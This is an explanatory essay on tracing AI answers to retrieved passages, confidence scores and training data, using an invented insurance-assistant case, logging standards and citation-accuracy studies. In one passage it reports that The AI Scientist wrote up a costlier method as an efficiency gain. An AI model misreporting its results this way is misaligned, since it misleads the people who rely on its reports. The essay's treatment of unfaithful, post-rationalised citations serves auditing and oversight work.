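# Tracing AI Outputs to Their Inputs: Retrieved Sources, Confidence Scores and Training Examples as Partial Explanations

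## The inputs of a deployed AI system and how an output can be traced to them

Tracing an AI output means finding out which inputs contributed to it: the user's question, the documents the system looked up, and the examples its developers trained it on. Operators do this when an answer turns out to be wrong or is disputed. They rely on the inputs because a modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can yet work out the full reason for an answer from those numbers. The inputs are mostly text and records that a person can open and check.

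Tracing an output to its inputs explains it only partly. Someone may find a document that supports the answer, learn how often the system is right at that level of confidence, or find a training example that resembles the new case. Each finding settles only one question about the output, and it is easy to mistake the answer to that question for the answer to another.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on an insurer's website how long they have to file a claim, and the assistant answers "60 days [2]". The bracketed number refers to a passage in the insurer's document store. The store holds the current policy, which allows 90 days, and a superseded policy, which allowed 60. Passage 2 comes from the superseded policy. A separate system that sorts incoming claims then marks the customer's claim as late, with a score of 0.93. The customer complains, and someone at the insurer has to find out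 what happened.

### What goes into an output

Both of the insurer's systems are machine-learning models, and a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model by running it on a set of examples, the training data, while an algorithm makes repeated small changes to the weights to reduce the model's errors. After deployment the weights usually stay fixed, and the training data affects outputs only through them.

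The claims sorter is a classifier. It assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, here "late" or "on time", usually with a confidence score, which is a number for how likely the label is to be right. The assistant is a language model. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Some of the output is based on parametric memory, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without being given a document.

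The user's question, or prompt, is only part of the text that goes into the system, which is called the context. The operator adds standing system instructions, such as "answer from the policy documents and cite the passage", which the user normally never sees. The context also includes earlier turns of the conversation and any documents.

Retrieval adds documents to a model's context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first searches a document store, then gives the passages it finds to a language model as context for the answer. The design was attractive because people can inspect and revise a document store, or replace it when the world changes, which is far harder to do with knowledge stored in a model's parameters. An insurer with a new policy can add a file without changing the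 model, but the old file stays in the store unless someone removes it.

The search itself has several steps. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a typical pipeline, which they built to assemble test questions. They cut each document into passages of 500 tokens, with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours. An embedding model turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get vectors that lie close together. The query got a vector as well, and the system fetched the ten closest passages. A second model, GPT-4o, scored those ten from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the best three went forward into the context. (Their query included the correct answer, a luxury that no deployed system has.)

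A passage can drop out at any of these steps, and then the language model never receives it. Vector similarity is also a poor way to tell which of two policies is in force, since an old version and a new one may share nearly all their words.

Many systems also use tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request in a set format. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes several early systems that search this way, including WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to operate a text-based web browser and answer from the pages it found. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. Each result goes into the context, and the next call depends on it. After fifty steps, the context may consist largely of text that no person wrote or chose. An operator who wants to know later what was in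 it needs a trace, which is a stored record of one run's inputs, versions, settings, intermediate steps and output.

### Why tracing can do without the mechanism

Full interpretability would be a complete account of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as specifying the whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) propose a practical test of whether people understand a network, which is whether they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve something else with it, such as finer control.

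To understand how a network works, researchers divide it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Even choosing the parts is hard. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that the other obvious units, attention heads and whole layers, are little better. The network may also use an algorithm that nobody would think to look for. One small model that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, did it with a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had aimed at full understanding for years, has turned towards work expected to benefit safety sooner.

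Tracing an output to its inputs requires less than explaining how the model works in general. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model made one particular decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Only the second question requires understanding the general mechanism. Experiments can answer much of the first. If the answer changes when the system is run again without a document, the document mattered, whatever happened in between. Medicine has long used trials in this way to show that a drug is effective before anyone can explain how it acts.

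Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for attributing an output to input features, training data or components inside the model share the same few techniques. The simplest is to remove something and measure how the output changes. Tracing covers the inputs and the training data. Some tracing methods need access to the model's weights for their calculations, but nobody has to understand what the weights mean.

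Even if the insurer knows whether passage 2 produced this answer, it can predict little about how the assistant will answer the next customer's question. The test for full understanding requires such predictions on new inputs, and tracing a single output does not provide them.

### Presence, support and contribution

An input can stand in three relations to an output, and ordinary talk of a model's "sources" runs them together.

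An input was present if the model received it during the run, and a good trace records whether it did.

A source supports a claim when, read on its own, it backs the claim. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution. A source can support what a model wrote even if the source was never in the model's training data or later inputs.

A source contributes to an output if it made a causal difference to it, and identifying such sources is called contributive attribution. A passage in the context can contribute, and so can a training example that is not in the context, because training on it changed the model's weights.

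A passage can support an answer without contributing to it, and this happens often enough to cause problems. Trinh and colleagues describe a page of software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model may have learned the same fact in training. If so, removing the page leaves the answer unchanged, and a method that measures contribution gives the page a score near zero even though it fully supports the answer. An irrelevant page would also score near zero, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two. A system that discards low-scoring passages could therefore discard the evidence a person needs to check the answer.

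A source can also contribute to a statement without supporting it. For example, a model may misread a fact in its context and produce a false statement, a case that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use in *ContextCite* to explain why they study contribution. A search for support may find nothing, since nothing in the context backs the statement, but a search for contribution finds the sentence that the model misread. The second result is much more useful to someone investigating the error.

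### One definition, several kinds of attribution

Worledge and colleagues fit support and contribution into a single formula. They define an attribution set as

A(Z, D, v, α) = { (z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α }

Here Z is the set of claim units, the stretches of output that need a source. A sentence may contain more than one claim. If it gives both Barack Obama's office in 2010 and the number of his children, a document that supports the first claim may not mention the second. D is the source domain, the collection to search, such as a document store, the web or the training data. The evaluator v takes one claim and one source and scores how far the source counts as an attribution for the claim, and α is the cutoff. The formula scores every pair of claim and source and keeps the pairs that reach the cutoff.

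The kind of attribution depends on the evaluator. In one example, a model asked for the diameter of the moon answers "3,475 kilometers". The strictest evaluator of support returns 1 if those words appear verbatim in the source and 0 otherwise. A looser one also returns 1 for a paraphrase, and another returns 1 for any source from which the claim logically follows. None of these evaluators examines the model, so the same sources would support the same answer from a different model.

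An evaluator can compare the model with a counterfactual one, trained on the same data minus the source in question. One version measures the change in loss, a numerical measure of how badly the model predicts the output. The other checks whether the content of the answer changes. If the model without the source answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the original figure does not follow from that answer. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because that is the original length in different units. An evaluator based on loss might count the source as contributing in both cases, because loss does not account for meaning. Worledge and colleagues proposed the content-based version as a direction for research and found that the existing methods for language models used loss.

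Their main definition of contribution covers only training sources, but an appendix suggests extending it to the context by asking what the model would have produced without a given source. Leaving out a passage takes one more run of the system, far less computation than the new training run needed to literally leave out a training example. The two problems have grown into separate fields. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) distinguishes context attribution, which studies how passages in the input affect a response, from training data attribution, which studies how training examples affect a model's predictions.

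The formula is useful even to people who will never compute it, because they can use it to question vendors. A vendor who promises that an assistant "shows its sources" should be able to say which claims it shows sources for, what collection the sources come from, and what test and cutoff are used to identify them.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A reader can tell from the text whether a source supports an output, but not whether the source contributed to it, so an explanation can look right and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that writers had often confused. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable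 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations were unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also distrust tests of whether explanations help people do their work, and they show the flaw with an invented system that highlights parts of the input as "important". It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the correct outputs more and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model produced its output.

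This is serious because of how people use explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because a clumsy one would at least put the judge on guard.

Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the system. One test erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies and loses information, so it will be wrong for some input. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree, as sufficient for a particular task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring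 that degree as an unsolved problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

### The questions in the insurer's case

The insurer does not have to solve that problem in general. It has one answer and one classification to account for, and each partial explanation addresses a different question about them:

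- The trace: which passages were in the context when the assistant answered, and was the current policy among them?
- A check of support: does passage 2, read on its own, back the answer that this customer has 60 days?
- A test of contribution: would the assistant still have answered "60 days" without passage 2?
- The confidence score: of the claims that the classifier scores at about 0.93, how many really are late?
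- The nearest training example, meaning the one most similar to this claim under a chosen measure of distance: which past claim is it, and what label did it carry?
- Influence, meaning how much an output would change if a training example were missing or had a different weight in training: which past claims pushed the score up to 0.93?

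## Recording and replaying a single run

The insurer first asks which passages the assistant was given when it answered "60 days". If the system stored the text it sent to the model, someone can check. Presence is the only relation between an input and an output that an operator can establish with near certainty, and only from a record made at the time. Nobody can infer the passages from the answer, because many different contexts could have led to the same two words.

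The safest record is the full assembled context, copied immediately before the call to the model. If a program instead logs every passage its search returned, the log may include passages that the program later dropped to fit the model's context limit and that the model never received.

### What a usable trace holds

An invented trace of the insurer's run might look like this:

| Item | Recorded value | Why it matters |
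|---|---|---|
| Model version | Requested "support-large"; the version of 1 August answered | One name can cover several sets of weights |
| Prompt version | System instructions, version 12 | New wording can change the answers |
| Full context | 2,914 tokens, word for word | Settles what was present |
| Passages sent (ID, content hash, retrieval score) | 1: claim form guide, a41c, 0.84; 2: 2023 policy, section 7, 9be0, 0.83; 3: contact page, 77d2, 0.80 | Identifies each document and its exact wording |
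| Passages rejected | 2026 policy, section 7, c05f, 0.79 | Distinguishes a low-ranked document from a missing one |
| Index version | 31 | A rebuilt index can return other passages |
| Threshold | Best three passages go forward | Explains why the fourth did not |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 4471 | Replay needs them |
| Tool calls | Policy search for "claim filing deadline" | The model's query may differ from the customer's question |
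| Post-processing | Replaced a passage ID with "[2]" | Separates the model's text from later edits |
| Output | "60 days [2]" | The customer saw this |

The insurer can answer its question from this trace, which shows that the context included passage 2 but not the current policy. The search found the current policy but ranked it fourth, a hundredth of a point behind a contact page. Many systems would log only the three passages included in the context, so the insurer couldn't tell whether the current policy had ranked too low or had never been in the store.

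A content hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character changes the code. If an employee corrects the 2023 policy file after the complaint and saves it under the same name, the passage ID still matches but the hash does not. The investigator then knows that the file now on the server is not the version the model received. The old wording can't be recovered from the hash, so the insurer also needs either the stored context or an archive of old document versions.

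The trace for the claims sorter can be shorter, but it needs to include the claim's data as the classifier received them, the model version, the score of 0.93, the threshold and the label. The threshold is easy to forget because it usually sits in program code outside the model. With the same score, the system marks this claim as late if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.95.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

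Replaying a run means putting its recorded inputs through the same versions of the system again. A replay can confirm that the trace is complete, and it allows experiments such as running the system without passage 2. For both purposes, the insurer wants the unaltered replay to produce "60 days" again, but it may not.

Sampling is the obvious reason a replay can produce different text. The system usually picks each token at random, favouring those the model rates as probable. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them, and at temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so a replay with the same seed should make the same draws. However, *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when the user fixes the seed and all the sampling settings.

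The cause lies in how computers round numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of storing fractions, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. The order of the additions affects the result, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that parallel processing does not fully explain why results vary. Engineers had commonly blamed it because a processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when the essay's test repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit.

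A server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size varies with how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, choose the order of their additions partly by batch size, so other customers' requests can change the rounding errors in the insurer's answer. Servers that run on other kinds of chip have the same problem, according to a passage from the essay quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Most of these errors are harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* counted 80 distinct outputs in 1,000 runs of a single prompt.

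The essay's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. With them, all 1,000 runs gave the same output, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Much of the work in 2026 has addressed this slowdown. *CoRun* measured a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication alone. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced every request in its batch through the slow kernels, which cut the server's throughput by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* instead keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape.

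Reproducing a run also depends on the software around the kernels, which decides how to split a long prompt into pieces and which earlier computations to reuse from a cache. *Vosti* (2026) argues that both the kernels and this software have to be deterministic, because invariant kernels cannot compensate for an engine that gives them different inputs.

*LLM-42* suggests that the loss of speed may be why deterministic inference remains largely confined to debugging and verification. An investigation is a kind of debugging, so the insurer could accept slow kernels for it. The replays would then agree with one another, but they would be guaranteed to match the original answer only if the original run had used the same deterministic setup, which a customer-facing assistant probably did not. The practical course is to store the original output and replay the run many times. If 38 of 40 replays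 give "60 days", the insurer has a baseline for measuring the effect of any change it makes to the inputs.

A run cannot be replayed without the model that produced it, however much the arithmetic improves. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov point out that providers update or replace hosted models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. An operator that rents a model through an interface usually cannot keep a copy of the old one.

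Documents change too. After the complaint, the insurer will want to delete the superseded policy at once. A replay that starts from the customer's question then searches the cleaned store and may well answer "90 days", which is correct but doesn't explain the answer this customer got. A replay that starts from the stored context skips the search and gives the model the same three passages as before. To replay an agent's run, the investigator has to feed the stored result of each tool call back to the model, because a fresh call to a website or database returns today's data.

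### From a log of actions to a record of evidence

Many operators have invented their own formats for this information. The main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with named fields, and the spans of a run together form its trace. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span covers one call to a model, which either generates a response or requests a tool call. The span's name normally includes the name of the model that the program requested. A separate field holds the name of the model that responded, so an investigator can compare the two, and another field holds retrieved documents.

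The official status of these conventions is still "Development", and the project has moved them out of its core definitions into their own repository. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a vendor's guide, warns that the new schema is unreleased and still changing, and that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data but mean different things by a model call. An operator that adopts the conventions now should therefore record which version it used.

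PROV, a general model of provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is older and more abstract. It describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the insurer's case, the passages and the answer are entities, search and text generation are activities, and the assistant and the insurer are agents. Links record that the generation used passage 2 and produced the answer. PROV also has a link for derivation, but if a program automatically records that the answer derives from passage 2, that record is only an assumption about what an investigator wants to find out.

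Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that records of this kind leave out the more basic matter of which evidence supports which claim. They write about deep research agents, which search the literature, run experiments and draft reports. In one of their cases, The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana, had to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet the finished manuscript presented it as an improvement in efficiency. The logs contained the code and the measurements but not how the system got from those measurements to that conclusion, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing that reasoning. Running the same steps again would not have shown how the system reached its conclusion the first time, because the model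 might have made different choices.

Rasheed and colleagues want each claim in a report to have its own links to evidence. They propose a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Its edges have types such as "supports" and "contradicts", and a "supports" edge carries a strength between 0 and 1. The graph allows several measurements:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
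- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source really backs the claim, meaning that its support strength exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detected and reported.
- Audit effort is the average time that an expert needs to verify a claim.

The paper's worked example is an invented report on whether retrieval makes answers more accurate, with four sources and three claims. When the system maps sources directly to claims, coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25 and contradiction transparency is 0. With explicit links, all three rise to 1. The example illustrates the definitions but does not test whether such graphs work at scale.

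The scheme misses the error in the insurer's answer. The answer makes one claim, "60 days", with one citation, and passage 2 does state a 60-day limit, so coverage and soundness are both perfect. Contradiction transparency would catch the error if both policies had been among the sources, but the current policy never reached the model, so a graph built from the three passages in the context contains no conflict. Because such a graph can be flawless even when the answer is wrong, there is reason to keep the ordinary log of rejected passages as well.

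Reasoning steps that a model writes itself are also a problem, because they are one more output and may be plausible without being faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of those words. The "supports" edges are more reliable because a person can check them by reading the source, but they don't show whether the source contributed to the output.

### Who holds which records

The insurer probably licenses the assistant from a software supplier, which rents the language model from another company. Piernot describes AI-assisted decisions as chains in which each organisation may hold a piece of the evidence, while the one that must explain a decision often lacks the records it needs. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log what goes in and what comes out, but often omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and post-processing,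 which make up most of the table above.

In a typical arrangement, the insurer would have the customer's question, the answer and its own policy documents. The supplier would have the system instructions, the search index and the code that chose three passages. Only the model provider would know which weights and serving software handled the request. The provider might also add instructions that never appear in the supplier's copy of the context, in which case even a careful record of what was in the context would be incomplete. The insurer can address much of this before an incident by specifying in its contracts which records each party keeps and for how long, since after a complaint it can only ask for whatever the others have kept.

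### How long to keep a trace

A trace that records the full context is the most useful kind, but also the most intrusive, because a customer who asks about a claim may mention an illness or a divorce, and the trace preserves it verbatim. An earlier OpenTelemetry text, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, made the capture of prompts and answers optional and required any tool that captures them to offer a way to turn this off, giving privacy as one of the reasons. An operator that turns it off keeps the timings but loses the evidence that a given passage was in the context. A compromise is to delete the text early, keep the passage IDs and hashes for longer, and suspend deletion for any run that someone disputes, though this fails if the dispute begins after the text has been deleted.

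The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, while the EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes this minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. The relevant duties are in three articles.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article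 does not mention prompts or retrieved passages.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. The text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both articles apply unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. They also let financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

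Both duties cover logs only "to the extent" that they are under the company's control. A company cannot store logs it does not have, but this limit leaves the evidence as scattered as Piernot found it. Article 21 lets a competent authority request a provider's logs, but it does not give that power to a customer with a complaint. (The Act's right to an explanation is separate.) Six months is also short for a dispute over an insurance claim. By comparison, Article 18 makes providers keep their technical documentation for ten years.

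None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before its start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties may not apply to the insurer at all, because Annex III's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and it doesn't clearly include answering questions about deadlines or sorting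 claims.

Companies that do come under Article 12 will look to technical standards for the details it omits. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what logs would record under the draft: error codes and severity, retries and fallbacks, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft prescribes no fixed schema. Much of the list suits failures that a program can detect. The assistant's "60 days" raised no error code, so a log with only those items could have shown a normal run.

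Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, when its European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached only public enquiry. prEN 18229-1 matters more in law, because providers that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the Act. DIN, the German standards institute, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its page for the logging standard, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the German version as a project. iTeh's catalogue entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

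## Whether a cited passage supports the answer

The insurer's trace shows that passage 2 was in the context, and a person can check whether it supports the answer just by reading it. The usual test is whether the claim is true when "according to this source" is added in front of it. Passage 2 passes this test because the superseded policy gives customers 60 days to file a claim.

The claim has to be complete before anyone can apply the test. "60 days" alone is neither true nor false, so a checker has to add the missing parts from the customer's question, such as which insurer and which deadline. A checker that adds too little may pass a claim that should fail.

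### How citations are made

Some systems generate citations as part of the answer. The model receives numbered passages and an instruction to cite them, and it generates "[2]" the same way it generates any other text. This process does not guarantee that passage 2 contains the claim.

Other systems add citations after the model has drafted an answer. A separate step compares each sentence with the available passages and cites the best match. If the model wrote the sentence from parametric memory, the citation is post-rationalised, even if the match is good. The same step can correct citations that the model wrote itself. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested several matching methods for a commercial product, including keywords combined with similarity of meaning, a fine-tuned model, and a small language model. Their corrections raised the system's overall accuracy by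 15.46% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 60% into about 69%.

A model provider can also build citation into its interface. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Citations API as returning each reference with its character positions in the source document. A reader can then go straight to the cited sentence instead of searching a forty-page policy for it. The reference points to real text, but that text may not support the claim.

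Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with attaching citations afterwards. Each of their four test sets came with a list of the right citations. Coverage is the share of those that appeared in the response. Correctness combines two other shares, the fraction of the system's citations that were right and the fraction of the right ones that it found, in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either share is low. These are the results for the most advanced methods:

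| Test set | Cited while writing | Attached afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions, short documents) | 21% correctness, 37% coverage | 42% correctness, 75% coverage |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% correctness, 65% coverage | 12% correctness, 78% coverage |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% correctness, 97% coverage | 26% correctness, 99% coverage |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 94% correctness, 27% coverage | 75% correctness, 74% coverage |

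Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between correctness and coverage, but only FEVER clearly shows one. On ALCE, attaching citations after the answer was written scored about twice as high on both measures. The FEVER result is also hard to interpret, because the 94% and the coverage figure must rest on different counts, yet the paper defines the two in nearly the same words. A system that finds only 27% of the right citations cannot have a harmonic mean of precision and recall above 43%.

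Two annotators from a university library also checked samples of the responses. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of responses with citations added after writing, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Adding a search step made a bigger difference than the timing of the citations. On FEVER, it raised citation correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would score.

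### Citation recall and precision

Suppose the insurer's assistant had written a longer answer from the same three passages: the claim form guide (1), the 2023 policy (2) and the contact page (3).

| Sentence | Citations | Do the cited passages support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You have 60 days to file a claim. | [2] | Yes |
| Fill in the claim form and attach your receipts. | [1] | Yes |
| You can send everything by post or by email. | [1] [3] | Yes: passage 1 gives the postal address, passage 3 the email address |
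| We usually pay within two weeks. | none | No |

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 0.75. Citation precision is the share of citations that either support their sentence alone or supply a necessary part of its support. All four citations do one or the other, so precision is 1.

If the assistant had added "[3]" to the last sentence, recall would still be 0.75, because the contact page contains nothing about payment times. Precision would fall to 4/5, or 0.8. A system can therefore keep its precision high by citing less, and anyone who looks only at precision will miss the uncited sentences.

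In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) traces this use of precision and recall to a 2023 audit of generative search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which people judged the citations. Saxena and colleagues instead compared citations with a fixed list. This takes less work, but it counts a good source as an error if the list omits it. The list can also include sources that don't support the answer. Jeong had a model write reference answers to biomedical questions and found that nearly all the papers they cited existed, but about 74% of them did not support the claim.

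### Checking support with a second model

People cannot read every source when a system writes thousands of answers a day, so operators and researchers use a second model to check the citations. A program splits each answer into single claims and fetches the text each claim cites. The second model then assesses whether the text entails the claim, meaning that the claim follows from the text.

Language models that judge whether a source supports a claim usually agree with people. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians on 300 cited medical claims and found agreement in 91.3% of cases. The model and the physicians differed mostly on claims that needed one step of inference. In one example, the source advised against a drug for patients whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. The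 physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading is defensible, since the source gives no dosing rule for patients with an eGFR above 30.

The measured rate of unsupported claims can vary substantially with the judge. Jeong used two models to check thousands of biomedical citations. One flagged 15.9% as failing to support their claims, and the other flagged 10.6%. The models agreed fairly well on a sample, with a kappa of 0.755 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In a small check, people who were not medical experts found fewer failures and agreed less with the models, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51. Two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

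Errors can also arise before the judge assesses a claim. In Jeong's first pass, a bug reduced about 11% of the claims to fragments of a reference, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) presents a checker for biomedical answers and warns that the checker can miss harmful claims and raise false alarms. It recommends using the checker for screening, with human oversight where the stakes are high.

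### How often deployed systems cite well

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. So at least one answer in eight had serious sourcing problems but no major accuracy problems.

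In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published a test in which 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. A program extracted every pair of claim and citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 81% and 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest support score and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest.

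The method may account for some of these failures. The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page when it scored relevance. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the support score, but if it applied there too, the judge would have failed claims whose evidence came later on the page. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a source intended for one sentence might have had to support several. Any claim the judge was uncertain about counted as a failure too.

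These objections do less to explain why fewer citations supported their claims when the researchers let two of the models search more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, about 80% of citations supported their claims for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, the share was 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, which had already dropped to 46% at a limit of 10. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Whatever the reason, an operator who raises the search limit to improve sourcing may make it worse.

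In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use through about 171,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people and including records of the searches. They also ran 1,000 prompts through the providers' APIs. The citation directly after a claim supported it for only 30% to 46% of claims. Citations elsewhere in the answer supported some of the others. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the assistant had not cited. An investigator could find these pages in a trace that keeps all the search results, but a reader of the answer could not.

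At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned. Amani and colleagues think these claims probably came from parametric memory. The unsupported claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The models used as judges agreed with people in 93% of the cases checked, though they were small and older, such as GPT-4o-mini for the ChatGPT data. The researchers chose them to avoid sending private conversations to another company.

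Amani and colleagues' 30% to 46% can't be compared directly with Onweller and colleagues' 39% to 77%, because the denominators differ. Amani and colleagues divided by all claims, with or without a citation, which makes their figure a kind of recall. Onweller and colleagues divided by pairs of claim and citation, so theirs is closer to precision. Systems score lower when whole answers are counted instead of individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models, while about 30% of individual statements were unsupported for GPT-4o with web search. If each statement has a 90% chance of support, independently of the rest, an answer with ten statements has a 35% chance of full support.

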